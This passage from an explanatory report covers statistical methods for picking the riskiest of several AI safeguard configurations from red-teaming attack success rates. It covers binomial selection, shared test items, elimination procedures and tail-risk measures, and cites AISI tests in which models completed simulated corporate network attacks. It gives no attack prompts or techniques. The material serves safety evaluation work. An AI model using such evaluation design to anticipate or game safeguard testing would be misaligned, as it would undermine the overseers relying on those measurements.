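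These percentages are limits on the worst case, which may be very different from the developer's five configurations. On a particular set of candidates, an adaptive procedure might match or even beat the static oracle, since the oracle cannot change its division in response to the scores. The theorem also concerns decay rates, which are a poor guide at 1,000 runs. But it does mean that showing a new procedure's shares converge to the static oracle's does not prove that its error falls as fast as the oracle's on every set of candidates.

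### What a procedure can still achieve

A remaining aim is minimax performance, which means doing as well as possible in the worst case after allowing for each problem's difficulty. Komiyama and colleagues use H₁ to measure difficulty and look for a procedure that keeps the error near exp(−R·T/H₁) for every set of means, with R as large as possible. The best R shrinks in proportion to 1/ln k. Delayed optimal tracking, a 2022 procedure by Komiyama and others, is minimax optimal for a general measure of difficulty, but it is far too hard to compute.

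The 2025 paper offers a practical substitute called Almost Tracking, which calculates target shares from the averages so far and assigns runs in batches. A simpler tracking rule would give each run to the candidate furthest below its target, so one candidate could receive all the runs for a long time after a sudden change in the estimates. Almost Tracking divides each batch among all the candidates that are below target, or only slightly above it, in proportion to their target shares. For scores with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, it attains the best R up to a constant factor. It keeps all the data and does not require the total budget to be set in advance, which is useful if testing may end early. In Komiyama and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data, it outperformed both Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving.

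A more modest aim is never to do worse than an even split. Qin posed this as a second open problem, and Successive Rejects shows why it is hard. Suppose all four rivals trail A by the same amount and all scores are normal with equal variances. Successive Rejects then drops its first candidate once each has received about 11% of the budget, whereas an even split would give each 20%. As the budget grows, the chance that A is dropped first falls about 10% more slowly than the total error of the even split, so the even split is better on these candidates when the budget is large enough.

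With only two candidates, adapting the division helps little. Wu and Zhou show that for normal scores, an even split always has at least half the decay rate of the best fixed division. For A and B alone, the best division under the normal approximation is about 51% to 49%. Goldberger reports that Wang and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result for success-or-failure scores: any procedure with a better decay rate than the even split on some pairs of success rates has a worse one on others.

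For three or more candidates whose scores are normal with equal variances, Goldberger, Imbens and colleagues (2025) constructed an elimination procedure that dominates the even split in decay rate. This answers Qin's second question for that case, but the developer's success-or-failure scores do not satisfy the equal-variance assumption, since their variances range from 0.09 for E to 0.21 for A.

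## What changes when each run only succeeds or fails?

A score of 1 for success or 0 for failure is called a Bernoulli outcome, whether the run is an attack or a task for the model. The number of successes in n independent runs has a binomial distribution. The true success rate p determines the variance of a single score, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

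Candidates can also tie. With 200 runs each, A and B finish with the same number of successes about 2.4% of the time, and with 50 runs each, about 8% of the time. The usual rule is to break ties at random, so the 13% chance of B beating A in the even split includes half of the ties. Ties are common when successes are rare. For example, if two configurations have true success rates of 0.002 and 0.001, 200 attacks on each will produce no successes against either about 55% of the time.

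### The hardest success rates

Sobel and Huyett adapted Bechhofer's approach to success-or-failure scores in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957). Their tables list the smallest sufficient number of runs per candidate, n, for 2, 3, 4 and 10 candidates, with δ from 0.05 to 0.50.

As with normal scores, a wrong selection is most likely when every rival is exactly δ behind the riskiest candidate, but the probability now also depends on the rates themselves. If the rivals have rate p and the riskiest candidate has rate p + δ, the variance of the difference between two scores is largest at p = (1 − δ)/2, where the two rates are equally far from one half. For δ = 0.05, the rates are 0.475 and 0.525, and a PCS of 95% with five configurations takes about 932 runs each. Assuming a variance of 0.25 gave 934.

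This location comes from the normal approximation, and Sobel and Huyett confirmed it only in the limit of large samples. Wu and Chen (2026), in *Least-Favorable Location for Binomial Top-t Selection*, worked out where the exact worst case lies. With two candidates, it is exactly at the centre for every n of 2 or more. With three or more candidates and one to be named, it lies slightly above the centre once n is large enough, at a distance of about

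(k − 2)·C·e^(−Γn)/√n,

where C and Γ are positive constants that depend only on δ.

The shift arises because two rivals can outscore the riskiest candidate at once. Each pairwise error is symmetric about the centre, since exchanging successes and failures turns one side into the other. The chance that both rivals outscore the candidate isn't symmetric, and near the centre it falls slightly as the rates rise. That outcome is still only one wrong selection, so the total error is the sum of the two pairwise errors minus the chance that both occur. Because the amount subtracted is falling at the centre, the total error peaks a little above it.

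The shift is too small to matter in practice. With four candidates and δ = 0.4, Wu and Chen calculated that the worst p is 0.0036 above the centre at 20 runs each and 0.00005 to 0.00006 above it at 80 runs each. For the developer's five configurations at 932 runs each, their formula gives a shift of about 0.001. An evaluator can safely use the central rates to calculate the sample size.

The decay rate shows how much easier the task becomes away from the centre. For two candidates with rates p and q and n runs each, the error falls exponentially in n at the rate

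−2·ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

At the centre this equals −ln(1 − δ²), so the pairwise error shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − δ²)ⁿ/√n. In the table, the difference stays at 0.05 and only the level changes.

| True rates | Decay rate per 1,000 runs each | Runs each for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 2.5 | about 540 |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 3.1 | about 430 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 9.3 | about 150 |
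| 0.05 and 0 | 51.3 | 45 |

A developer who knows that attacks rarely succeed can therefore use a much smaller sample. Sobel and Huyett offered an alternative specification for experimenters who already know something about the success rates. If the developer is sure that none of the five rates exceeds 0.30, the hardest remaining case is 0.30 against 0.25, and roughly 740 runs each are enough. If no rate exceeds 0.10, roughly 250 each are enough. The guarantee depends on that upper limit being correct.

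### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

A tolerance of 0.05 makes sense for configurations A to E, but it is useless if at most 5% of attacks succeed against every configuration. All of them are then within 0.05 of the riskiest, even if attacks succeed fifty times as often against one as against another. The evaluator could instead state the indifference zone as a ratio of success rates or as an odds ratio. If p is the attack success rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), the expected number of successful attacks per failed attack. The odds ratio is one configuration's odds divided by another's.

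| True rates | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Runs each for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.25 | 68 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.02 | about 800 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 2.00 | about 8,100 |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | about 13,500 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | about 800 |

These numbers use the normal approximation. Each tenfold drop in both rates multiplies the required runs by about ten or twelve, because the comparison depends on the number of successes. At rates of 0.20 and 0.10, 68 runs per configuration yield about 20 successes in total. At 0.002 and 0.001, it takes 8,100 runs per configuration to yield about 24.

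The scale should depend on which harm concerns the team. If every successful attack does similar damage and the number of attempts is fixed, the difference in attack success rates is proportional to the extra damage. A ratio is better for finding whether one safeguard fails twice as often as another, but the ratio of 0.99 to 0.98 is close to 1 even though the second configuration resists twice as many attacks. The odds ratio is symmetric in successes and failures, so it works for rates near 0 and near 1.

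No fixed sample size can guarantee a target PCS for every pair of rates with a ratio of 2, because the true rates could be so low that no candidate has any successes, and the selection is then a random guess. This is also true of odds ratios, but not of differences. To get a guarantee, the evaluator has to assume a minimum rate or let the number of runs depend on the results.

For two candidates, a simple sequential rule gives such a guarantee. It tests both in pairs of runs and stops when one is s successes ahead. Sobel and Weiss (1969), in *Play-the-Winner Sampling for Selecting the Better of Two Binomial Populations*, derived a formula equivalent to

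PCS = θˢ/(1 + θˢ),

where θ is the odds ratio. The PCS doesn't depend on the rates in any other way. A lead of five successes gives at least 97% whenever the odds ratio is 2 or more. Testing takes about 48 runs each on average for rates of 0.20 and 0.10, and about 4,700 for 0.002 and 0.001. It never stops if both true rates are zero, so the evaluator still needs an upper limit on the number of runs.

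### Small counts and zero successes

The normal approximation is least reliable for candidates with few expected successes, such as configuration E with its 13 runs under OCBA. At E's true rate of 0.10, the exact chance of four or more successes in 13 runs is 3.4%, but the uncorrected normal approximation gives 0.6%. The standard continuity correction, which measures from 3.5 successes instead of 4, raises this to 2.1%. This error is dangerous because the approximation understates how often chance successes make a safe candidate look risky.

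A candidate with no successes has a sample variance of zero, so OCBA may never test it again. But its true success rate may not be zero. After 200 runs with no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is still 1.5%. After n such runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The evaluator can avoid a zero variance by using a Bayesian estimate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. With *a* = *b* = 1, every rate is equally likely before any runs, and the estimate after *x* successes in *n* runs is (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After no successes in five runs, the estimate is 0.14 and there is a 12% probability that the true rate is above 0.30, so the candidate stays in contention.

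This prior can mislead when successes are rare. No successes in 200 runs gives an estimate of 0.005, which is five times too high if the true rate is 0.001. The estimates are also a poor way to pick the riskiest candidate when some have had far fewer runs than others, since a candidate with no successes in five runs would rank as riskier than one with 20 in 200. That ranking is a good reason to test the first candidate more, but not to call it the riskiest. Results from earlier models could supply a more realistic prior.

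Another remedy is to require a minimum number of runs, so that a candidate worth finding is unlikely to show no successes. Keeping the chance of no successes below 1% takes 13 runs if the candidate's true success rate is 0.30, 44 if it is 0.10 and 2,301 if it is 0.002. Before testing starts, the evaluator therefore has to decide how low a rate still matters.

When the number of runs is fixed, the normal approximation is hardly needed, because a computer can add up the exact binomial probabilities of every pair of counts that leads to the wrong choice, plus half the probability of each tie. For two candidates at the hardest rates, with n runs each, this sum reduces to the chance of more than n successes in 2n runs with success rate (1 − δ)/2, plus half the chance of exactly n.

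### Stopping early

With success-or-failure scores, the evaluator can sometimes tell which configuration will win before the planned runs are finished. If each configuration is to have 200 runs and A already has 60 successes, a rival with 141 failures can reach at most 59 successes, so it can't catch up. Stopping at that point, which statisticians call curtailment, doesn't change the selection.

Bechhofer and Kulkarni's procedure stops slightly earlier, as soon as no rival can do better than tie. *Equal probability of correct selection for bernoulli selection procedures* gives a general theorem that explains why the PCS nevertheless stays the same for every set of success rates. The simplest case has two candidates and one planned run each. The evaluator tests only one, chosen at random, and selects it if it succeeds or the other if it fails. The PCS is the same as with both runs, (1 + p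 − q)/2, where p is the higher success rate and q the lower.

Curtailment saves only a modest number of runs when success rates are low. If the developer's configurations all performed exactly as expected, C would be ruled out after 175 runs and E after 156, but the test would still take about 880 of the 1,000 runs. The reduction could be much larger for a factory comparing suppliers, a use that Bechhofer (1985) proposed. With a pass rate of 0.90 for the best of five suppliers and 0.80 for the others, the same calculation gives about 600 runs. *Optimal Properties of the Bechhofer-Kulkarni Bernoulli Selection Procedure* (Kulkarni and Jennison, 1986) describes a variant for three or more candidates that minimises the expected number of runs when all the success rates are small. *Selection among Bernoulli populations in comparison with a standard* (Buzaianu, 2019) applies curtailment to a related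 task, in which the candidates must also be compared with a standard.

Play-the-winner sampling also changes the order of the runs. The evaluator tests the same candidate again after a success and moves on to the next after a failure. The rule comes from clinical trials, where it is meant to give fewer patients the worse treatment. Sobel and Weiss compared it with equal sampling for two candidates, stopping under both rules when one candidate was a set number of successes ahead. For a small difference δ and a high required PCS, play-the-winner needed fewer runs only if the average of the two success rates was above 3/4.

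Attack success rates are usually far below that. Hoel and Sobel, in *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, calculated the total runs needed for a PCS of 95% when two success rates are 0.2 apart. Play-the-winner took an average of 94.5 runs when the rates were 0 and 0.2, but 13.5 when they were 0.8 and 1. By Sobel and Weiss's formula, equal sampling takes between 37 and 40 runs however high or low the two rates are.

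The developer can use this by counting each resisted attack as a win. The evaluator then keeps attacking one configuration until an attack succeeds, moves on to the next, and drops a configuration once its count of resisted attacks is far enough ahead of another's. Attack success rates of 0.2 and 0 become resistance rates of 0.8 and 1, so the average total falls from 94.5 to 13.5 runs.

The gain is smaller for the five configurations. Hoel and Sobel extend both sampling rules to more candidates by dropping any that falls too far behind. With δ = 0.05 and a PCS of 95%, the permitted deficit is 22 successes under equal sampling and 72 under play-the-winner. If every comparison followed its average course, equal sampling would need about 1,330 runs, play-the-winner about 3,120, and the version that counts resisted attacks about 1,240. Equal sampling is therefore nearly as good as that last version,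 and it is easier to run in batches.

Under another stopping rule, inverse sampling, testing continues until one candidate reaches a fixed number of successes. Berry and Young (1977) prove in *A Note on Inverse Sampling Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population* that play-the-winner and equal sampling then have the same probability of correct selection (PCS), but play-the-winner uses fewer runs. At low success rates the two are almost identical, because nearly every run fails and sends the evaluator to the next candidate. Schriever pointed out that an earlier play-the-winner procedure for three or more candidates needs very large samples at low rates and never ends if all the rates are zero. His truncated version limits the number of runs.

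### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Agentic tests often have so few runs that these details matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

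By Fisher's exact test, if the two models were equally capable and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of any difference.

Someone who has to name the more capable model should still name Mythos Preview. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 90% probability that its true rate is higher, and the expected shortfall from naming it is just under one percentage point. With only ten attempts per model, these figures depend heavily on the prior. For a guarantee that covers all success rates, the exact calculation shows that ten attempts per model ensure a PCS of 95% only if the true rates are at least 0.36 apart. Reducing that difference to 0.10 would take about 134 attempts per model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that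 a model processes) per attempt, so the larger test could use up to 13.4 billion tokens per model.

Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Even a first completion can be weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. If another model failed all ten of its attempts, Fisher's test comparing the two would give a p-value of 0.21, and the second model's true success rate could be as high as 26%.

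Very high success rates cause the same trouble. On the six longest tasks in a separate set of narrower cyber tests, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to estimate how long a task the models can handle. For the network attack, AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. This can provide more evidence per attempt than pass or fail, because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3. But the model that gets furthest on average may not be the one that completes the attack most often.

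## How many runs are saved by giving every candidate the same test items?

If the developer draws a fresh set of attacks for each configuration, A may by chance face weaker attacks than B and look safer than it is. Giving every configuration the same attacks removes this source of luck. Simulation researchers call the method common random numbers, because simulations that share their random numbers face the same random conditions. *Ranking and Selection* (Görder and Kolonko, 2014) explains that the method works when conditions difficult for one candidate tend to be difficult for the others too.

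### The variance of a difference

Let X and Y be the scores of two candidates on the same item. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is the correlation between the two scores multiplied by both standard deviations. With separate items it is zero, and the variance of the difference between A's and B's scores is 0.21 + 0.1875, or about 0.40. If their scores on shared items have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is about 0.12 and the variance of the difference drops to about 0.16. The developer then needs about 60% fewer items for the same accuracy.

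If A and B get different test items, about 225 of 1,000 pairs of attacks would succeed only against A and 175 only against B. If they get the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.6, these numbers fall to about 106 and 56. A still leads by 50, but chance is less likely to hide that lead because far fewer pairs have different outcomes.

| Correlation between A and B | Variance of the difference | Items for a 5% error | Chance that B outscores A on 200 items |
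|---|---|---|---|
| −0.38 (lowest possible) | 0.55 | about 590 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.40 | about 430 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | about 300 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | about 170 | 4% |
| 0.88 (highest possible) | 0.05 | about 50 | almost 0 |

The correlation can't reach 1, because the two success rates differ. It is highest when every attack that works against B also works against A. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the limit for any two success rates. For A and B it is

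√(0.25 × 0.70/(0.30 × 0.75)) ≈ 0.88.

For A and E, whose rates are further apart, the limit is only about 0.51. Sharing items can therefore help most with candidates that have similar success rates, which are also the hardest to tell apart.

In the example, sharing items could reduce error more than optimizing how the runs are divided. With 200 shared items and a correlation of 0.6 between A and B, the summed error of the even split falls from 0.141 to about 0.048, even if sharing doesn't improve the comparisons with C, D and E. The best division of 1,000 runs on separate items has a summed error of 0.065.

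Sharing items doesn't make the estimate of A's own rate more accurate. If the 200 attacks happen to be unusually weak, all five configurations will look too safe, so sharing items doesn't help a team compare A with a release limit. Sharing does reduce the winner's curse. If all five configurations have a true rate of 0.30, the top score exceeds that rate by 3.8 points on average when the scores are independent, but by only about 2.4 points when every pair has a correlation of 0.6.

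### Procedures that accept correlated runs

Rinott's procedure assumes that the candidates' scores are independent. It also sets each candidate's number of runs from that candidate's own variance, which stays the same when the items are shared, so giving every candidate the same items would not reduce the number of runs.

Kim–Nelson uses the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores, so it automatically benefits from shared items. Its guarantee still holds because it relies on Bonferroni's inequality, which adds up the error probabilities of separate comparisons and is valid however those comparisons depend on one another. With δ = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.6, B would typically be eliminated after about 170 items instead of 420.

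Clark and Yang (1986) and Nelson and Matejcik (1995) designed two-stage procedures for correlated runs. In Clark and Yang's procedure, the evaluator runs all candidates on the same initial items and calculates the sample variance of the difference for every pair. If S² is the largest of these variances, each candidate needs t²S²/δ² runs, including the initial ones, where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution for an error of α/(k − 1). For the developer, with 50 initial items and δ = 0.05, this is about 850 runs per candidate if S² is 0.40 and about 430 if it is 0.20. Rinott's procedure takes at least 2,800 runs across all candidates, so Clark and Yang's needs fewer only if S² is below about 0.26. Nelson and Matejcik pool the data from all candidates into a single variance estimate. This makes the estimate more stable, but it assumes that the difference has the same variance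 for every pair, which is unlikely for configurations as unequal as A and E.

### Unequal numbers of runs

OCBA saves runs by testing some candidates much more than others, but pairing works only on items that both candidates have been tested on. If A has 458 runs and E has 13, they can share at most 13 items. Even with a correlation of 0.4, sharing these would lower the variance of A's observed lead over E by only about 3%.

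Fu and colleagues (2007) extended OCBA to correlated runs. Their derivation treats the covariances as known, so in practice the evaluator has to estimate them from a first stage. The main change is in the variance of A's observed lead. If every candidate works through the items in the same order, the variance for candidate i is

vᵢ = σ_A²/n_A + σᵢ²/nᵢ − 2Cov(A, i)/max(n_A, nᵢ).

Under ordinary OCBA, an extra run on A always lowers the variance of A's lead over B, but when the two share test items, an extra run on A alone can raise it. Suppose A and B have both been run on the same 200 items, their results have a correlation of 0.6, and the standard error of A's lead is 0.0282. Running A alone on another 200 items raises the standard error to 0.0294, because those items change A's average without changing B's. Running both configurations on 100 more shared items takes the same number of runs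 and lowers the standard error to 0.0231. Strong correlation therefore favours equal numbers of runs among close contenders.

Görder and Kolonko's procedure allows unequal numbers but keeps as much overlap as possible. Applied to test items, it works like this:

1. Put the items in one fixed order. (For language models, this order should be random, so that the first items are not all easy or all on one topic.)
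2. Give every candidate the first n₀ items.
3. Divide each new batch of runs, giving more to candidates in comparisons that are still in doubt, especially those with uncertain averages. Each candidate continues from the first item it has not yet faced.
4. Stop when the estimated probability of a correct selection reaches the target.

Each candidate has then faced the items in order from the start of the list, so a candidate with more runs has faced every item that a candidate with fewer runs has. This lets the procedure correct a candidate's average for the items it has not faced. Suppose A has 400 runs and B has 200. If A did worse on the first 200 items than on all 400, those items were probably harder to resist than usual, so B's true rate is probably lower than its observed rate. The procedure lowers B's estimate by a fraction of the difference between A's two averages. That fraction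 is the covariance divided by A's variance, about 0.57 here. The correction reduces the standard error of A's lead to 0.0264, so A's extra runs are useful again, although giving both candidates 100 more shared items would still be better.

Görder and Kolonko simulated 20 candidates with normally distributed scores and correlations from −0.9 to 0.9, and report that their procedure used fewer runs than KN++ and another sequential Bayesian procedure. Their stopping rule uses an approximation that they checked by simulation but did not prove. Their procedure also needs at least as many initial items as there are candidates to estimate all the covariances reliably. With success-or-failure scores, even that may be too few, because a candidate with no successes has no measurable correlation with any other.

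### Correlations between language models

Most benchmarks already give every language model the same questions, but evaluators often calculate the uncertainty as if each model had answered different ones. Miller (2024) made an early case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for using paired differences between models and for adjusting standard errors when questions come in related groups.

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing in 40 comparisons between models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. For the same statistical power, a formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. The middle half of the ratios fell between 1.60 and 2.75, and the extremes were 1.33 and 5.39. When two models have similar success rates, pairing divides the number of items needed by about 1/(1 − correlation), so the median corresponds to a correlation of about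 0.53, and the extremes to about 0.25 and 0.81. The 0.6 in the example is within this range, but the comparisons used ordinary capability tests on older models, and attacks on safeguards may behave differently.

Applying the saving from shared items to the wrong formula can leave a test far too small. Kotawala gives the example of two models with success rates of 0.65 and 0.60 and a correlation of 0.30. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level needs 1,028 shared items. Three of five common formulas and calculators give only 515 after multiplying by 0.70 to allow for the correlation, because they include the variance of only one model's scores when the difference depends on both.

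Close models can still be hard to rank with pairing. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. By the same standard of 80% power, the benchmark was too small to detect the observed gap in four of the nine comparisons. This standard is stricter than a 95% chance of ranking two models correctly, and takes about 2.9 times as many items. After Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, the benchmark was too small for six comparisons. Two that had seemed to have plenty of questions now needed more than three times as many as the benchmark contains.

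Grouping matters because one model may do better than another across a whole subject, so the questions in that subject are not independent evidence. The same problem could arise with 200 attacks that consist of 40 basic tricks in five wordings each. Suppose the difference between A and B has a correlation of 0.3 across wordings of the same trick. The variance of their average difference is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the attacks were independent, so the 200 attacks give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The chance that B outscores A rises from 4% to about 12%, which removes most of the benefit of pairing. A trick that works equally well against both configurations doesn't cause this problem, because its effect cancels in the difference. The developer would do better to use 200 different tricks, or at least to estimate the variance from the average difference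 for each trick.

If grading answers takes much more work than generating them, the team can also choose which answers to grade. An item on which A and B get the same result doesn't help show which is riskier, and with a correlation of 0.6 this is true of 84% of items. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) tests a method called Select-LLM, which starts with the items on which the models agree least and then picks those that best distinguish the top scorers. On 23 datasets, it identified the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer graded items than the strongest alternative. On six of them, picking the items with the least agreement did better at first. Items chosen for disagreement are not a random sample, so a team should not use their plain average to estimate attack success rates.

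### Synchronized Successive Rejects

Elimination procedures avoid most of the conflict between sharing items and giving candidates unequal numbers of runs. In Successive Rejects, all remaining candidates have had the same number of runs at the end of each phase. If they also follow the same item order, they have all been tested on the same items, and only the eliminated candidates have been tested on fewer.

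*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) describes Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), which uses this property by adding paired comparisons to Successive Rejects. The method has no settings to tune, and its performance guarantee improves as the models become more similar. If A's and B's results on the same items had a correlation of 0.6, pairing would cut the developer's chance of naming the wrong configuration with Successive Rejects from about 9% to about 2%, under the normal approximation. The final comparison between A and B uses 279 shared items, and the lower variance makes it as precise as a comparison using about 700 separate items per configuration.

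Lyu and colleagues tested SySRs on 15 standard benchmarks. It had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with, and it needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably in the worst case. They report that it can cut the evaluation budget for finding the best model by a factor of three.

An outside test was less favourable to SySRs. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) compared SySRs and several other methods with its own procedure, GittinsEval, which treats the candidates' scores as independent. At low budgets, GittinsEval generally matched or beat the non-Bayesian methods, including SySRs, and its advantage was larger on tests with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt. With 100 items and a tenth of all possible runs, the usual schedule of Successive Rejects gives each of 1,500 candidates only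 two items before it starts dropping candidates, which is too few for pairing to help much. The stronger version of GittinsEval also started from typical scores taken from the same data, which an evaluator of new models would not have. The paper lists better use of correlations between candidates as future work, so the two approaches might be combined.

### When sharing stops helping

In an adaptive attack, a human or automated attacker changes each attempt in response to the model's earlier answers. A and B may start from the same forbidden request but soon face different prompts, so they share only the difficulty of the request. Recording the attacks on A and replaying them against B would restore the pairing but bias the result, because the attacker tailored those prompts to A's weaknesses. A would look riskier even if both configurations were equally vulnerable to a fresh attack.

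Randomness in the model's answers also limits the saving. If an attack succeeds against A half the time, A's result on one attempt depends partly on chance unrelated to B. Suppose differences between items account for half the variance of each configuration's scores, and independent run-to-run randomness accounts for the rest. The correlation between the two configurations' scores then can't exceed 0.5, so sharing items can save at most about half of them. If every attack had the same chance of success against a given configuration, sharing would save nothing.

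Xie and colleagues used five independently generated sets of answers to 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 questions about everyday physics, and found that overall scores changed little between sets. However, an average over 1,000 items is stable even when single answers vary a lot, so this result doesn't show that the limit on the correlation is high. An evaluator can estimate the limit by repeating a few items several times. Repeating every item is usually wasteful, because using the same number of runs on new items reduces the variance of the difference at least as much.

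Sharing items increases the number needed when the candidates' results are negatively correlated. Suppose A's filter blocks coded requests but misses role-play, and B's does the reverse. An item list with many role-play attacks would make A look riskier and B look safer. At the lowest correlation that their success rates allow, −0.38, the developer would need about 38% more items than with separate lists. The developer would see a strongly negative correlation in a first stage on shared items and could then switch to separate random samples of attacks. Neither choice helps if the attacks do not represent those that the model will face in use.

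## How can the candidate with the worst tail be found?

Suppose a grader scores the harm of each answer from 0 to 100. A steady model scores 2 on every run, while an erratic model scores 0 on 99% of runs and 100 on the other 1%. The steady model has the higher mean, 2 versus 1, so a procedure that compares means is likely to select it as the riskiest. But the worst 1% of the erratic model's answers average 100, compared with 2 for the steady model.

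The erratic model is also easy to misjudge. There is a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance that it gives no harmful answers in 200 runs and so looks perfectly safe. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 459 runs.

Whether the mean or the tail matters more depends on what the scores measure. If an answer that scores 100 does fifty times as much damage as one that scores 2, and damage adds up, the steady model is worse over many uses. The tail matters more if a single answer can do irreversible damage, or if the grading scale understates the worst outcomes. A scale that stops at 100 may give the same score to an answer that endangers ten people and one that endangers thousands.

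### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Let τ be the fraction of worst outcomes that concerns the team, such as 0.05, and let p = 1 − τ. If F(x) is the probability of a score of x or less, the quantile at level p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. Financial firms call it the value at risk. To estimate it from n runs, the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position np, rounded up. With 200 runs, the estimate of the 95% quantile is the 190th score.

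Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction τ:

CVaR = (1/τ)·∫ Q(u) du, with u running from p to 1,

where Q(u) is the quantile at level u. The usual estimate is the average of the nτ highest scores.

A quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The erratic model's 95% quantile is 0, below the steady model's 2, but its 99.5% quantile is 100. Its CVaR over the worst 5% is 20, because a fifth of those outcomes score 100 and the rest score 0.

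Both measures are much harder to estimate than a mean. For large n, the variance of the estimated quantile is p(1 − p)/(nf²), where f is the probability density of the scores at the quantile. The variance of the CVaR estimate is Var(max(X − Q(p), 0))/(nτ²), where X is a single score. The table applies these formulas to 200 runs whose scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1.

| Measure | True value | Scores expected in the tail | Standard error | Runs needed to match the mean's accuracy |
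|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | – | 0.07 | 200 |
| 95% quantile | 3.00 | 10 | 0.31 | 3,800 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 4.00 | 10 | 0.44 | 7,800 |
| 99% quantile | 4.61 | 2 | 0.70 | 19,800 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5.61 | 2 | 1.00 | 39,800 |

The standard errors in the last two rows are rough because they depend on about two scores. CVaR estimates also tend to be too low. For the worst 1% of the erratic model's answers, 200 runs have a 13% chance of giving an estimate of 0, a 27% chance of giving 50 and a 60% chance of giving 100. The average estimate is 73, while the true value is 100. Even so, one harmful answer is enough to make the erratic model's estimate higher than the steady model's, so the selection is correct 87% of the time.

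### Selecting by quantile

Whether an estimated quantile is above some value x depends only on how many scores fall below x. For this purpose, each run reduces to a yes-or-no outcome. Shin, Broadie and Zeevi (2022), in *Practical Nonparametric Sampling Strategies for Quantile-Based Ordinal Optimization*, use this to find the decay rate of the error when each candidate gets a fixed share wᵢ of the runs. If A is now the candidate with the highest quantile, the rate for the pair A and i is the smallest value, over all x, of

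w_A·I_A(x) + wᵢ·Iᵢ(x), where Iᵢ(x) = p·ln(p/Fᵢ(x)) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − Fᵢ(x))).

The slowest pair again determines the overall rate. A procedure could estimate every Fᵢ from the scores and keep recalculating the best shares. These shares converge to the right values, but Shin and colleagues found that the procedure selects poorly at realistic budgets because it has to estimate whole distributions. It is also slow, taking 2,379 seconds for a single step with 4,000 candidates.

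Their alternative, Quantile Divergence, needs only the quantiles and the densities at them. It approximates the rate for each pair by

gapᵢ²/(2(v_A/w_A + vᵢ/wᵢ)), where vᵢ = p(1 − p)/fᵢ².

This is the rate for normal scores with vᵢ in place of the variance, so the best division of runs resembles OCBA's. A faster, adaptive version updates its estimates after each batch, as sequential OCBA does. It estimates each density by counting the scores near the quantile, giving closer scores more weight. If another candidate ties with the leader, the next batch goes to whichever of the two has had fewer runs. Otherwise, the leader gets the batch if it has had fewer runs than the square-root formula requires (with vᵢ in place of the variance). If the leader has had enough runs, the batch goes to the candidate with the lowest approximate rate.

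With 4,000 candidates, a step takes 0.135 seconds. The theory behind Quantile Divergence assumes smooth distributions with a positive density. Graders often give whole-number scores, and a version for these replaces the density with the average slope of the cumulative distribution function F between two quantiles. The shares of the test runs that Quantile Divergence assigns are nearly optimal only if the two highest quantiles are close together.

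In simulations with normal, heavy-tailed and whole-number scores, the adaptive version made fewer wrong selections than an even split. In the normal and heavy-tailed tests, the correct answer was the candidate with the highest 10% or 1% quantile. All candidates were centred on the same value, so this was the one whose scores varied least. With the signs reversed, that is a search for the safest tail. In a search for the worst tail, the correct candidate is often the one with the most variable scores, and its quantile is harder to estimate.

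### Very high thresholds

Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization*, warn that quantile methods are hardly usable for extreme quantiles because too few scores fall that far into the tail. They compare candidates by the probability that a score exceeds a high threshold, but estimating this probability by counting exceedances does not solve the problem. They prove that, under a mild condition, even with the best division of runs, the rate at which the probability of choosing the wrong candidate decays with more runs approaches zero as the threshold rises.

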